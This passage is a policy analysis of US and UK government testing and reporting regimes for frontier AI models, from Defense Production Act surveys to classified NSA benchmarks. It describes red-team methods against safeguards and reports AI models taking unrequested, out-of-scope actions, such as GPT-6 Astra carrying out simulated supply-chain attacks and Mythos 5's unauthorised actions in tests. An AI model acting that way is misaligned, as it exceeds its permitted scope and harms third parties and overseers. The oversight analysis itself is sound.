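The third step seems sound, because an army that wants to use a model has good reason to ask how it behaves under attack. The fourth is much weaker. Adversaries can misuse almost any advanced technology, so a president who relied on that argument alone could demand safety data from nearly every industry. Officials may use Section 705 only if no federal agency already has adequate data. NIST signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, but two voluntary agreements could hardly replace an industry-wide survey. No court had ruled on the dispute when Trump revoked the order.

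### What confidentiality the Act gives

Under section 705, officials may not publish or disclose information that the president considers confidential, or that a company supplied with a request for confidential treatment, unless the president finds that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A company that wilfully refuses to answer faces the same maximum penalty.

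The clause protects far more than the Seoul commitments would, because a company can keep a result from the public just by asking, without the reason it would need under Seoul. BIS went further and promised to treat everything submitted under the proposed rule as confidential, so the 31% score, the jailbreak wording and the working exploit from the hypothetical test would all get the same protection. A request under FOIA, the law that lets anyone ask for federal records, would probably fail, because FOIA exempts records that another statute protects.

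The clause's effect on sharing within government is less clear. Until 1992, section 705 also contained a paragraph that expressly barred giving an old price-control office's information to other federal agencies. The remaining clause, as printed in the U.S. Code, doesn't mention other agencies, so BIS could argue that it was free to pass red-team results to, say, the Department of Homeland Security. Sharing them would make sense, because an office that surveys industry is not an obvious choice to evaluate a red-team test involving biological weapons.

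### The survey of January 2024

The order gave Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring reports. BIS sent a survey on 26 January to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. Its press release calls the survey a pilot, but the proposed rule describes it as mandatory. Major AI developers and computing providers had sent in their first answers by September, according to *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, a client note from the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

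The public learned very little about those answers. Neither the proposed rule nor the press release names a company that replied, describes a red-team result or mentions any action officials took in response. The closest either comes to a finding is the proposed rule's estimate that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. BIS also wrote that the threshold for models was higher than "all or virtually all models in use", citing public research by Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI models, rather than its own survey.

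This fits the confidentiality clause, and with so few companies, even a total might have revealed confidential information. But it also means nobody outside government can tell whether the reports were useful. Officials may not have read them, or they may have compared several developers' biological tests and found a serious weakness in one of them.

### The proposed quarterly reports

BIS released its proposed rule on 9 September 2024. The rule would have required both developers and computing providers to report on an ongoing basis, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development* (2024). It would have covered US citizens, permanent residents, US organisations (including their foreign branches) and anyone located in the United States. A foreign company training its models abroad would not have had to report.

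Reporting would have started with a quarterly email to BIS from any company that had carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquired a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would then have sent questions. The dates in the right-hand column are invented.

| Step | Deadline in the proposed rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Company notifies BIS | 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January | 15 April |
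| BIS sends questions | None | 1 May |
| Company answers | 30 days | 31 May |
| Company completes an incomplete answer | 14 days after BIS asks | BIS asks on 10 June; company resubmits by 24 June |
| Company clarifies its answers | 7 days, unless BIS grants an extension | BIS asks on 1 July; company replies by 8 July |
| Company sends its next notice | Next quarterly date | 15 July |

A company that stopped large training runs and bought no more clusters would still have to confirm this each quarter. After seven consecutive confirmations, it could stop sending them until it had something new to report. If it last reported activity on 15 April, the seventh confirmation would be due 21 months later, on 15 January.

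How much detail a company had to give would depend on the questions. These had to cover the order's three items but could go beyond them, and BIS added a fourth item, which covered other information about the models' safety and reliability, or about risks to national security. The explanation in the Federal Register attributes this item to section 4.2(a)(i) of the order, which doesn't contain it. The fourth item would have let BIS ask about tests on subjects beyond the interim four, such as tests on nerve agents.

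BIS's proposed section added no new penalty and would have relied on the Defense Production Act, under which a wilful failure to report can bring a $10,000 fine or a year in prison. A training run of 10^26 operations costs many millions of dollars, so the fine would hardly matter to a company that could afford such a run. The risk of prison might matter to an executive, but prosecutors would have to prove that the failure was deliberate. The government's power to ask a federal court to order compliance is probably a more useful threat.

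The proposed timetable suited a survey of industry better than a check before release. Suppose a company answers BIS's questions in February, red-teams its model in March and launches it on 1 April. Its next notice is due on 15 April. Even if BIS sends questions the same day, the company has until 15 May to answer, more than six weeks after the launch. A bad red-teaming result would not have required an earlier report, because only training runs and clusters counted as reportable activities. The proposed rule also gave BIS no power to delay a launch.

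The proposed rule's wording on training also had a loophole. The order counted all the computing power used to train a model, whereas the rule asked about any "training run" above 10^26 operations. A developer could train a model in two stages of 6 × 10^25 operations each, 1.2 × 10^26 in total, and argue that neither run was large enough to report. BIS could reply that it had defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data, but an explicit threshold for total computing power would have been safer.

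### Frequency, storage and thresholds

BIS took public comments until 11 October 2024. It asked in particular how often companies should report, how to collect and store the answers, and where to set the thresholds.

Frontier models change quickly, and a company could train, test and release one between two annual reports, which favours quarterly notices. The argument against them is the burden on companies. BIS expected the survey to take all new respondents together 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies shared the work equally, each would spend about 333 hours, or two months of one person's time. That is a small burden for a large technology company, even if the true figure were several times higher. But much of the work would fall to the few people who understand the tests, which would take them away from testing.

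Storage is the harder problem, and BIS called the information "extremely sensitive". Besides the red-team results, its files would describe how each company protects its weights, so a spy who got in would learn how to steal them. The criminal penalties that may deter an official from leaking won't deter a foreign intelligence service. The Act offers a partial solution by letting a company keep its records where they are if it gives the government a certified copy or formally agrees with it on what the records contain. BIS could have used such agreements for jailbreaks and exploits and kept only a summary.

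BIS's proposed rule kept the order's threshold of 10^26 operations for general models but left biological models to a separate survey. Under the rule, a developer would not have had to notify BIS of a biological model trained with 10^24 operations, ten times the order's limit. For clusters, the rule raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre. A company could therefore not have avoided reporting a cluster by splitting it between two sites with a fast connection.

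### After the revocation

BIS had not issued a final version of its proposed rule when Trump took office, so the rule had no legal force. On 20 January 2025 he revoked the 2023 order, which contained the instruction behind both the survey and the proposal. Three days later he told officials to review everything done under that order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his own AI policy. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, an article by the law firm Jenner & Block about a separate rule on chip exports, calls the 2023 order "now-repealed".

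It is harder to establish what formally happened to the proposal. The government's *Regulatory Reform Report* lists the regulatory and deregulatory actions that agencies completed in the fiscal year ending in September 2025. Only one of its nine entries for the Commerce Department is from BIS, and it concerns firearms licences. The list therefore gives no sign that the new administration adopted the reporting rule. It doesn't record a withdrawal either, although it includes at least one proposal that another department withdrew, on salmonella in poultry. This is weak evidence that Commerce let the proposal lapse without formally cancelling it, because the list counts actions under Trump's deregulation order and doesn't cover every abandoned proposal. Withdrawn rules normally appear as "completed" actions in the Unified Agenda, the government's regular list of planned regulations, according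 to the Congressional Research Service's *Second Trump Administration Releases First Unified Agenda, Listing Upcoming Regulations*.

Trump's revocation of Biden's order did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later administration could use section 705 to send developers another survey, and critics could raise the same objections. The Act also still protects the answers from 2024. Officials can't publish what a company gave them in confidence unless a president finds that secrecy harms national defence, but the company can publish its own red-team results.

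## Voluntary testing agreements between developers and governments

While the Bureau of Industry and Security was surveying AI companies, NIST, also part of the Commerce Department, was negotiating to test AI models itself. Its AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI in June 2025, signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. UK AISI also tests both companies' models under voluntary agreements.

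### How a testing agreement works

A developer gives government testers a model, often before its release. The testers try to get dangerous help from it and to break its safeguards, then tell the developer what they found. The developer makes changes, and the testers may test it again. The public learns only what the government or the developer decides to publish.

Government testers can get much more than early access to a chatbot. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company supplied versions of its models that ranged from completely unprotected to fully protected. It also shared prototypes of its filters, documents on how they fit together, a record of known weaknesses and its detailed rules on prohibited requests. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to each added layer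 of protection. Unlike ordinary attackers, who see only that a request failed, they could also see the scores that the filters gave each attempt and tell whether a new wording came closer to working.

*Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar help that OpenAI gave UK AISI. Testers could read the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for misuse, and OpenAI switched off the system that bans accounts. OpenAI points out that real attackers would have none of this help. A successful attack by these testers is therefore weak evidence that an outsider could repeat it, but their failure is better evidence of safety than an outsider's failure would be.

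In the United States, testers can come from several agencies. CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of government experts who regularly give feedback on evaluations. NIST said in its May 2026 announcement that the agreements support testing in classified environments, where staff can use secret information about weapons or foreign hackers.

The public knows who signed the agreements, that they cover testing before and after release, and that developers receive feedback. NIST's announcements don't include the text of the agreements. They don't disclose how many days before a launch the testers get a model, which versions a company must supply, or how long the government keeps the records. They also omit who approves results for publication, whether the developer can veto publication, and how much notice a developer must give before withdrawing.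 These omissions matter less than they would in a contract because the 2024 documents were memoranda of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes as not legally binding.

### The American agreements since 2024

The first two agreements gave the institute access to "major new models" from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, released on 29 August 2024. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. FedScoop noted at the time that the agreements went further than the companies' earlier promises to the White House, because officials could now examine the models.

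On 24 October 2024, the Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* made the institute the government's main point of contact for voluntary testing. Under the memorandum, the institute would lead unclassified tests on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models that act on their own. The Department of Energy would lead on nuclear risk, and the National Security Agency would develop the ability to run classified cyber tests.

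Biden gave the institute 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to pursue tests of at least two frontier models before their release, "subject to private sector cooperation". The institute had to share the risks it found with the president's national security adviser, with other agencies as appropriate, and with the developer. Other agencies that tested models had to send the institute their results within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. At least once a year, the institute had to send the president a summary report covering its findings, whether any problems needed fixing, whether the fixes worked, and how good the testing methods were.

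The memorandum's section on testing did not require any of this to be published, and it gave the institute no power to delay a release. If officials decided that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute was to send the finding and any recommendations to the developer.

The Trump administration kept the agreements but renegotiated them. A Commerce spokesperson told Axios that the deals with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). NIST doesn't list the changes but says they reflect the commerce secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan, which Trump issued in July 2025. The stated purposes also shifted from 2024, when NIST wrote about safe and trustworthy AI, to 2026, when its announcement included the goal of helping officials understand "the state of international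 AI competition".

That announcement, on 5 May 2026, added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes the five companies as every major American frontier lab, but that list omits Meta. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, a figure that is hard to interpret because NIST doesn't name the models or explain whether several tests of one model count separately.

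### Published tests of American models

In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested two models before release, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic and OpenAI's o1, and published a report on each. They compared the models with earlier ones on biology, hacking and software tasks. o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking exercises, against 35% for the best of the earlier models. The institutes also disclosed that the American testers had used public jailbreaks to get past Sonnet's built-in safeguards in most cases. They did not publish their private test questions.

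In September 2025 the institutes left most of the public reporting to the companies. OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The testers first thought the weaknesses were useless to an attacker, but later found a way to combine them with an attack on the model itself. The combination worked about half the time and could have let a skilled attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. UK AISI separately sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports about its safeguards against biological misuse.

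Anthropic described several kinds of attack that government testers had used against its filters, and said that one jailbreak had led it to redesign its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack. It gave no success rates, and neither company's account included the total number of attempts or the number of weaknesses still open. Anthropic did mention a recent jailbreak that it was still using to improve its safeguards, so it didn't only report problems it had already solved.

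CAISI's own account was much shorter. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), released on 25 September, contains no findings or figures. It refers readers to the companies' posts, as does UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. The institutes presumably agreed with the posts, since they recommended them. But the companies chose what to tell the public about government tests of their products, and readers have no independent account to compare with theirs.

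UK AISI published more in 2026. In April it reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, succeeded at expert-level hacking tasks 73% of the time, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. In May it tested a newer version on two cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. The model completed one range, The Last Ones, in six of ten attempts and the other, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in three of ten, according to results quoted by Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

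Ten attempts is a small sample, so a model that succeeds in six of them could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The tests show that Mythos Preview can complete both attacks, but give only a rough idea of how reliably.

UK AISI also shortened its estimate of how long such abilities take to double, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026, The Decoder reported. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded even the faster trend, though UK AISI didn't know whether they marked a new trend or a one-time jump.

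UK AISI tested what GPT-6 Astra would do without being told to, using a pre-release version that OpenAI supplied with its cyber filters switched off. In a full simulation, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were outside the model's assignment. It did this in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Because the filters were off, the figure doesn't measure how often the product customers use would do the same.

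### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

On 30 September 2025, five days after publishing a notice about OpenAI and Anthropic that gave no figures, CAISI released a detailed evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It compared them with four American models on 19 public and private benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, while the American models answered 8%. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to obey malicious instructions that testers had planted. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

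CAISI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, followed in December. It focused less on security and more on ability and censorship. The model solved 40% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark, while OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73.5%. But in the score table of NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, it beat every American model on a set of school mathematics problems. Its answers agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points when the questions were in Chinese, compared with 7% in English.

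In spring 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. To estimate such gaps, CAISI places models on a single scale, using a method from school testing that gives every model an ability and every task a difficulty, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), 400 points on the scale multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points better solves it about 91% of the time (odds of 10 to 1). CAISI then finds the American model with a similar score and checks its release date. GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, had overall abilities similar to those of an OpenAI model from December 2025, so it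 was about six months behind.

The GLM-5.2 report is 21 pages long and describes test conditions in detail, including token budgets, model settings and the active safeguards. It also contains scores for three American models:

| Benchmark (CAISI's score, %) | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing exploits for known browser flaws | 57.2 | 40.7 | 38.1 | 21.4 |
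| Hacking puzzles | 65.6 | 70.5 | 48.4 | 39.3 |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 80.1 | 78.0 | 60.7 | 41.7 |
| School mathematics (one of three sets) | 99.5 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 98.6 |

For these ability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models without the companies' external filters, but the models could still refuse, so their scores may understate what they can do. CAISI tested safeguards separately, with the American companies' filters on. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without adding filters, because people who download the model would get it that way. CAISI warns that Z.ai's own service might give different results.

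GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused any of the ten exploit-writing tasks that had no openly malicious purpose. CAISI left out the wording of its private questions, including all those on biology.

UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot AI launched the model and before the company planned to let people download it. They tested Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, a simulated network range with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes caution that the range has no active defenders and contains a deliberate route for the attacker. They describe the size of the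 network but not the route, so they can use the range again.

The text of the Kimi K3 report doesn't name the American models behind the average of 28.5. It also gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on the exploit benchmark, while CAISI's own report that month gives 21.4%, and doesn't explain the difference. The discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion, since Kimi K3 scored 32% and the leading American models did much better, but it shows why outside experts want to see test conditions as well as scores.

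Neither July report includes results on censorship. Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained about this in a letter to Lutnick (Khanna, 2026). The Action Plan had directed CAISI to "publish evaluations of frontier models" from China for alignment with Communist Party talking points, though only "as appropriate".

### Why the Chinese models got more attention

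Between September 2025 and July 2026, CAISI published five reports about Chinese models, one of them with UK AISI. It doesn't appear to have published a comparable report about any American model in that time. The score tables contain a lot about American models, including Mythos Preview, which most people couldn't use, but CAISI included those models for comparison. It left OpenAI and Anthropic to describe what its testers had found with privileged access. Overall, CAISI published more about Chinese models than American ones, especially about weaknesses.

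CAISI's instructions are the simplest explanation. The Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of Chinese models. As NIST describes the plan, CAISI is also supposed to assess American models, but without the same instruction to publish. The timing is consistent with this explanation, since both institute reports devoted to American models came out before the plan. However, the instruction to publish evaluations of Chinese models doesn't forbid CAISI from publishing evaluations of American ones.

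Access also differs, because CAISI can download most of these Chinese models without asking the developer, whereas American developers share unreleased models and confidential documents with it. This is a good reason to withhold information about prototypes and filter design, but not about products already on sale, which CAISI could test as an ordinary customer, as GAO did with four chatbots. CAISI's table also includes precise hacking scores for an American model with restricted access, so it can publish such results, at least in a report on Chinese AI.

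The risk that attackers could use the information doesn't explain the pattern either. A hacker gains at least as much from reading that GLM-5.2 never refused to write exploits as from reading the same about an American product, because anyone can download GLM-5.2 and remove its safeguards. If CAISI had worried mainly about helping attackers, it would have been more careful with the Chinese models.

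CAISI also depends on the goodwill of American developers, but not on DeepSeek's. If OpenAI disliked a report, it could send its next model later or not at all. The argument that confidentiality encourages candour applies here too. But UK AISI depends on the same companies and still published striking results about Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra by name, so a tester can publish such results and keep its access, at least for a while.

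The remaining explanation is political. Lutnick used the DeepSeek evaluation to advertise American products, and a report about a weakness in ChatGPT would not have served that purpose. White House officials had also reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing assessments before the July reports came out. If so, the halt had exceptions, and both known ones concerned Chinese models. But CAISI's staff don't seem to have skewed the results. They called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable model that anyone could download, and found it harder to hijack than other such models.

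The plan's instructions are hard to separate from politics, because the same administration wrote the plan and oversees CAISI. Together, the instructions and politics explain which models CAISI publishes on better than secrecy or danger does. They give no reason to distrust the scores, but someone who read only CAISI's publications would learn much more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than about those of American models.

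### What direct access adds

A company's report can contain only the tests the company thought of and chose to describe. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI gave the model a private programming test that could not have been in its training data, and found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. Z.ai had published no benchmark results on hacking, hijacking or safeguards, so officials had no developer results to check in those areas.

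Direct access also lets testers follow up on a result. CAISI's team could have reported the two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent as harmless, but it kept working and found that they weren't. In the hypothetical hacking test, a government tester who saw the model fail 69% of the expert attempts could have raised the token budget and found the higher success rate. An official who received only the developer's verdict would not have known to ask about the budget.

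Giving every model the same test also lets governments compare models from different companies. Two companies may report hacking scores from different tasks with different budgets, so nobody can tell from the scores which model is more dangerous. A government tester can run both models on The Last Ones.

A tester with a few days before a launch may find less than a company's own team does in months, and CAISI can't order a company to fix anything. The mandatory reports to Commerce would have reached officials even if the companies objected, but would have let the companies choose the tests. A testing agreement lets officials choose the tests but doesn't guarantee that they will get access to the next model.

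### When a developer withholds a model

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving UK AISI access, although it had given access to similar American organisations, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the Financial Times. Anthropic had not explained the decision when TNW published *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The Cabinet Office said only that UK AISI was still working closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic.

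The decision came weeks after UK AISI reported unauthorised actions by the previous model, Mythos 5, during its tests. There is no direct evidence that the institute lost access for publishing this unwelcome result, and Anthropic had publicly acknowledged the episode itself, though the timing might suggest a connection.

Ticong (2026) points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that a later review can still find problems, but UK AISI missed the chance to test the model before launch, when Anthropic could still have changed its safeguards. The institute could study Claude Fable 5.1, the generally available version of the same underlying model, but Fable blocks some of the work that Mythos allows.

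Later that month the problem spread to OpenAI. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that UK AISI would get no access to new models from either company. Anthropic had now declined to submit a model twice in a month. The Seoul commitments offer Britain little help because the UK government is not the home government of either company.

CAISI is better placed because the main developers are American and want good relations with Washington. Anthropic's agreement remained in place even after the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk in March 2026. But CAISI has no permanent basis in law, as Tom's Hardware notes, so an administration could close it or give it other work even if every developer were still willing to take part.

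If a developer withholds even one model from testing, it can distort what a government knows. Developers have the most reason to withhold a model when they expect a bad result or a delayed launch, so untested models may be more dangerous than tested ones. An institute that tested nine out of ten models could correctly report that all nine had adequate safeguards while knowing nothing about the tenth.

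## Classified testing in the United States since June 2026

Most results that CAISI and UK AISI published came from unclassified tests, so testers and developers could decide what to release. An official who releases a classified result without permission can go to prison. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which ordered a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The order gave the leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own.

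### What classification does to a result

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the general rules on classified information. To classify a result, an official with the authority to do so must judge that disclosing it could damage national security. The level depends on how severe the damage could be: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. Anyone who reads a classified result must have a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know it for their work.

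A developer has no special right to see a classified result about its own model. Suppose the NSA tests the hypothetical hacking model, and the model breaks into a network by a method the NSA uses against foreign governments. The agency could give the company an unclassified verdict and show the full log to a cleared employee in a secure room. That employee couldn't describe the method to uncleared colleagues who build the company's filters, or add the log to ordinary training data. Clearances normally go only to US citizens, and about a third of Anthropic's staff are not citizens, according to Mentat's *Export controls, turned inward* (2026), an article on a small website. A company could therefore know its model has a problem but be unable to assign its best people to fix it.

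The rules are different for what a company discovers by itself, because the 2009 order lets officials classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it. If the developer finds that a larger token budget raises the model's success rate to 54%, officials can't classify that figure. But if the NSA repeats the test and also gets 54%, it can classify its own result. A company that has heard the NSA's result in a briefing might then have to prove that any figure it publishes came from its own test, so a cautious lawyer would probably advise it not to publish.

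The 2009 order also forbids officials to classify information to hide mistakes or prevent embarrassment. This ban is hard to enforce because most people who might object can't see the classified information.

### Nuclear secrets

Information about nuclear weapons is the main exception to the rule about private discoveries. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which Congress kept when it rewrote the Act in 1954. The category covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons and the production of the nuclear material in them, unless the government has declassified the information. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen discovered it.

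In 1979 the government relied on this rule to get a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, which its author had written without access to secret documents. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether the rule is constitutional.

A chatbot could combine scraps of public text into a correct detail about a weapon, as that author did. On a strict reading of the Act, the company's server would then hold Restricted Data. The company's testers might not know it, because they would need the secret answer to confirm that the model's was right.

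Anthropic dealt with this by working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after America's nuclear weapons. The arrangement began in 2024 and had four steps:

1. Anthropic put a version of Claude on a Top Secret computer system, where NNSA experts tried to get dangerous help from it.
2. The NNSA kept its findings secret but gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation may be about building a weapon. The list was controlled but not classified, so ordinary engineers could use it.
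3. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts nuclear conversations into worrying and harmless ones, and tested it on artificial conversations.
4. The company began running the classifier on real conversations with Claude and offered to share the approach with other developers.

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier was about 96% accurate in preliminary tests. So the public learned how the safeguard works and roughly how well, but not what Claude had told the NNSA's experts. Anthropic also has to trust the NNSA's list of warning signs. If the NNSA left one out because it was secret, the classifier may miss it and nobody at the company would know why.

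This arrangement would be harder to apply to hacking. Few people have a good reason to ask how to shape a bomb's plutonium core, so a filter can block the subject without annoying many customers. But a hospital's security team asks many of the same questions as a criminal trying to hack the hospital. A short unclassified list might not separate the two, and a longer one might reveal the methods the NSA wants to protect.

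### The text of Executive Order 14409

Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Homeland Security Department's cybersecurity agency 60 days, until 1 August, to create a benchmark and a framework. NIST's director has a consulting role. The order does not mention CAISI.

Section 3(a) requires the agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" to assess models' advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The agencies are to share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer may get its result but has no right to it.

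The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. Grammatically, the phrase refers to setting the threshold. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, Rosen and O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, take it to mean that the director also decides which models qualify. Under either reading, the NSA has the final say.

Section 3(b) describes a voluntary framework in which a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered and give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, who get the model early to strengthen their defences.

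Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer's planned release to trusted partners, though press reports often describe them as a review before public release. If a developer plans to give partners a model on 1 October, officials could have it from 1 September, and the public might not get it until November. The 30 days apply to covered models, so officials would first have to determine that the model was covered, and the order sets no time limit for doing so.

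Government access is subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements". These terms appear to protect the developer from leaks by the government. The order doesn't settle whether they can also stop a developer from announcing what the government found. That would depend on the framework or on a separate agreement. In *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, the law firm WilmerHale advised its clients to expect careful negotiation over what they hand over and who receives it.

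The NSA now decides what counts as dangerous, which is a larger change from the earlier Commerce agreements than classified evaluation by national security agencies. WilmerHale describes such evaluation as new, but NIST had said in May that those agreements supported testing in classified environments.

Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Under the order, a developer can therefore refuse to take part and still launch its model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. The order also has no equivalent of the reporting duty Biden imposed in 2023, and it does not require anyone to publish anything about a test.

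### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic received a letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June ordering it to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the *Complaint* (2026) filed by the nonprofit Protect Democracy in a lawsuit over AI secrecy. Anthropic shut the models down for everyone.

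The letter used export controls, which restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to require a licence for the two named models, as an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog explains. The ban on mandatory licensing in section 3(c) didn't prevent this, because it limits only what that section of the order authorises.

The public learned very little about the findings behind the letter. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* reports that the administration's stated concern was the models' potential to bypass their security restrictions. That wording doesn't make clear whether officials feared that users would jailbreak the models or that the models would evade their own controls. Mentat quotes Anthropic as complaining that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Three days after the letter, Rozenshtein found the legal authority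 plausible but the facts unclear.

*The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, quotes an outside cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings and concluded that the model's testers were "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI". If she is right, the model was doing legitimate work. But she is one reviewer, and a harmless question can still get an answer that would help an attacker. Readers would need the prompts, or at least a description of the answers, to judge between her and the government.

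Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after first letting a limited group of trusted partners use Mythos 5. FedScoop reports that the two sides had agreed on guardrails. To judge whether the agreement fixed the problem, the public would need attack success rates from before and after it, or at least an independent tester's findings on how they compared. These accounts of the suspension include neither, so it is unclear whether officials found a serious weakness and made the company repair it or shut down two products for 18 days over ordinary security questions.

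The suspension also made the new framework look less voluntary. In late June OpenAI agreed to limit its next models to partners that the government had vetted, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). A source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Commerce had just acted against Anthropic, which gave other companies a strong reason to want that.

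### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time but wouldn't describe its contents. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, an official effectively conceded that the framework is unclassified, saying that "just because things are unclassified" the government was not going to "broadcast them to everyone".

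Officials presented the framework to companies the next day. The guests included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and some smaller companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that companies had earlier seen a draft and sent back changes, but that they could not scan or photograph the document at the August meeting, so they were working largely from memory.

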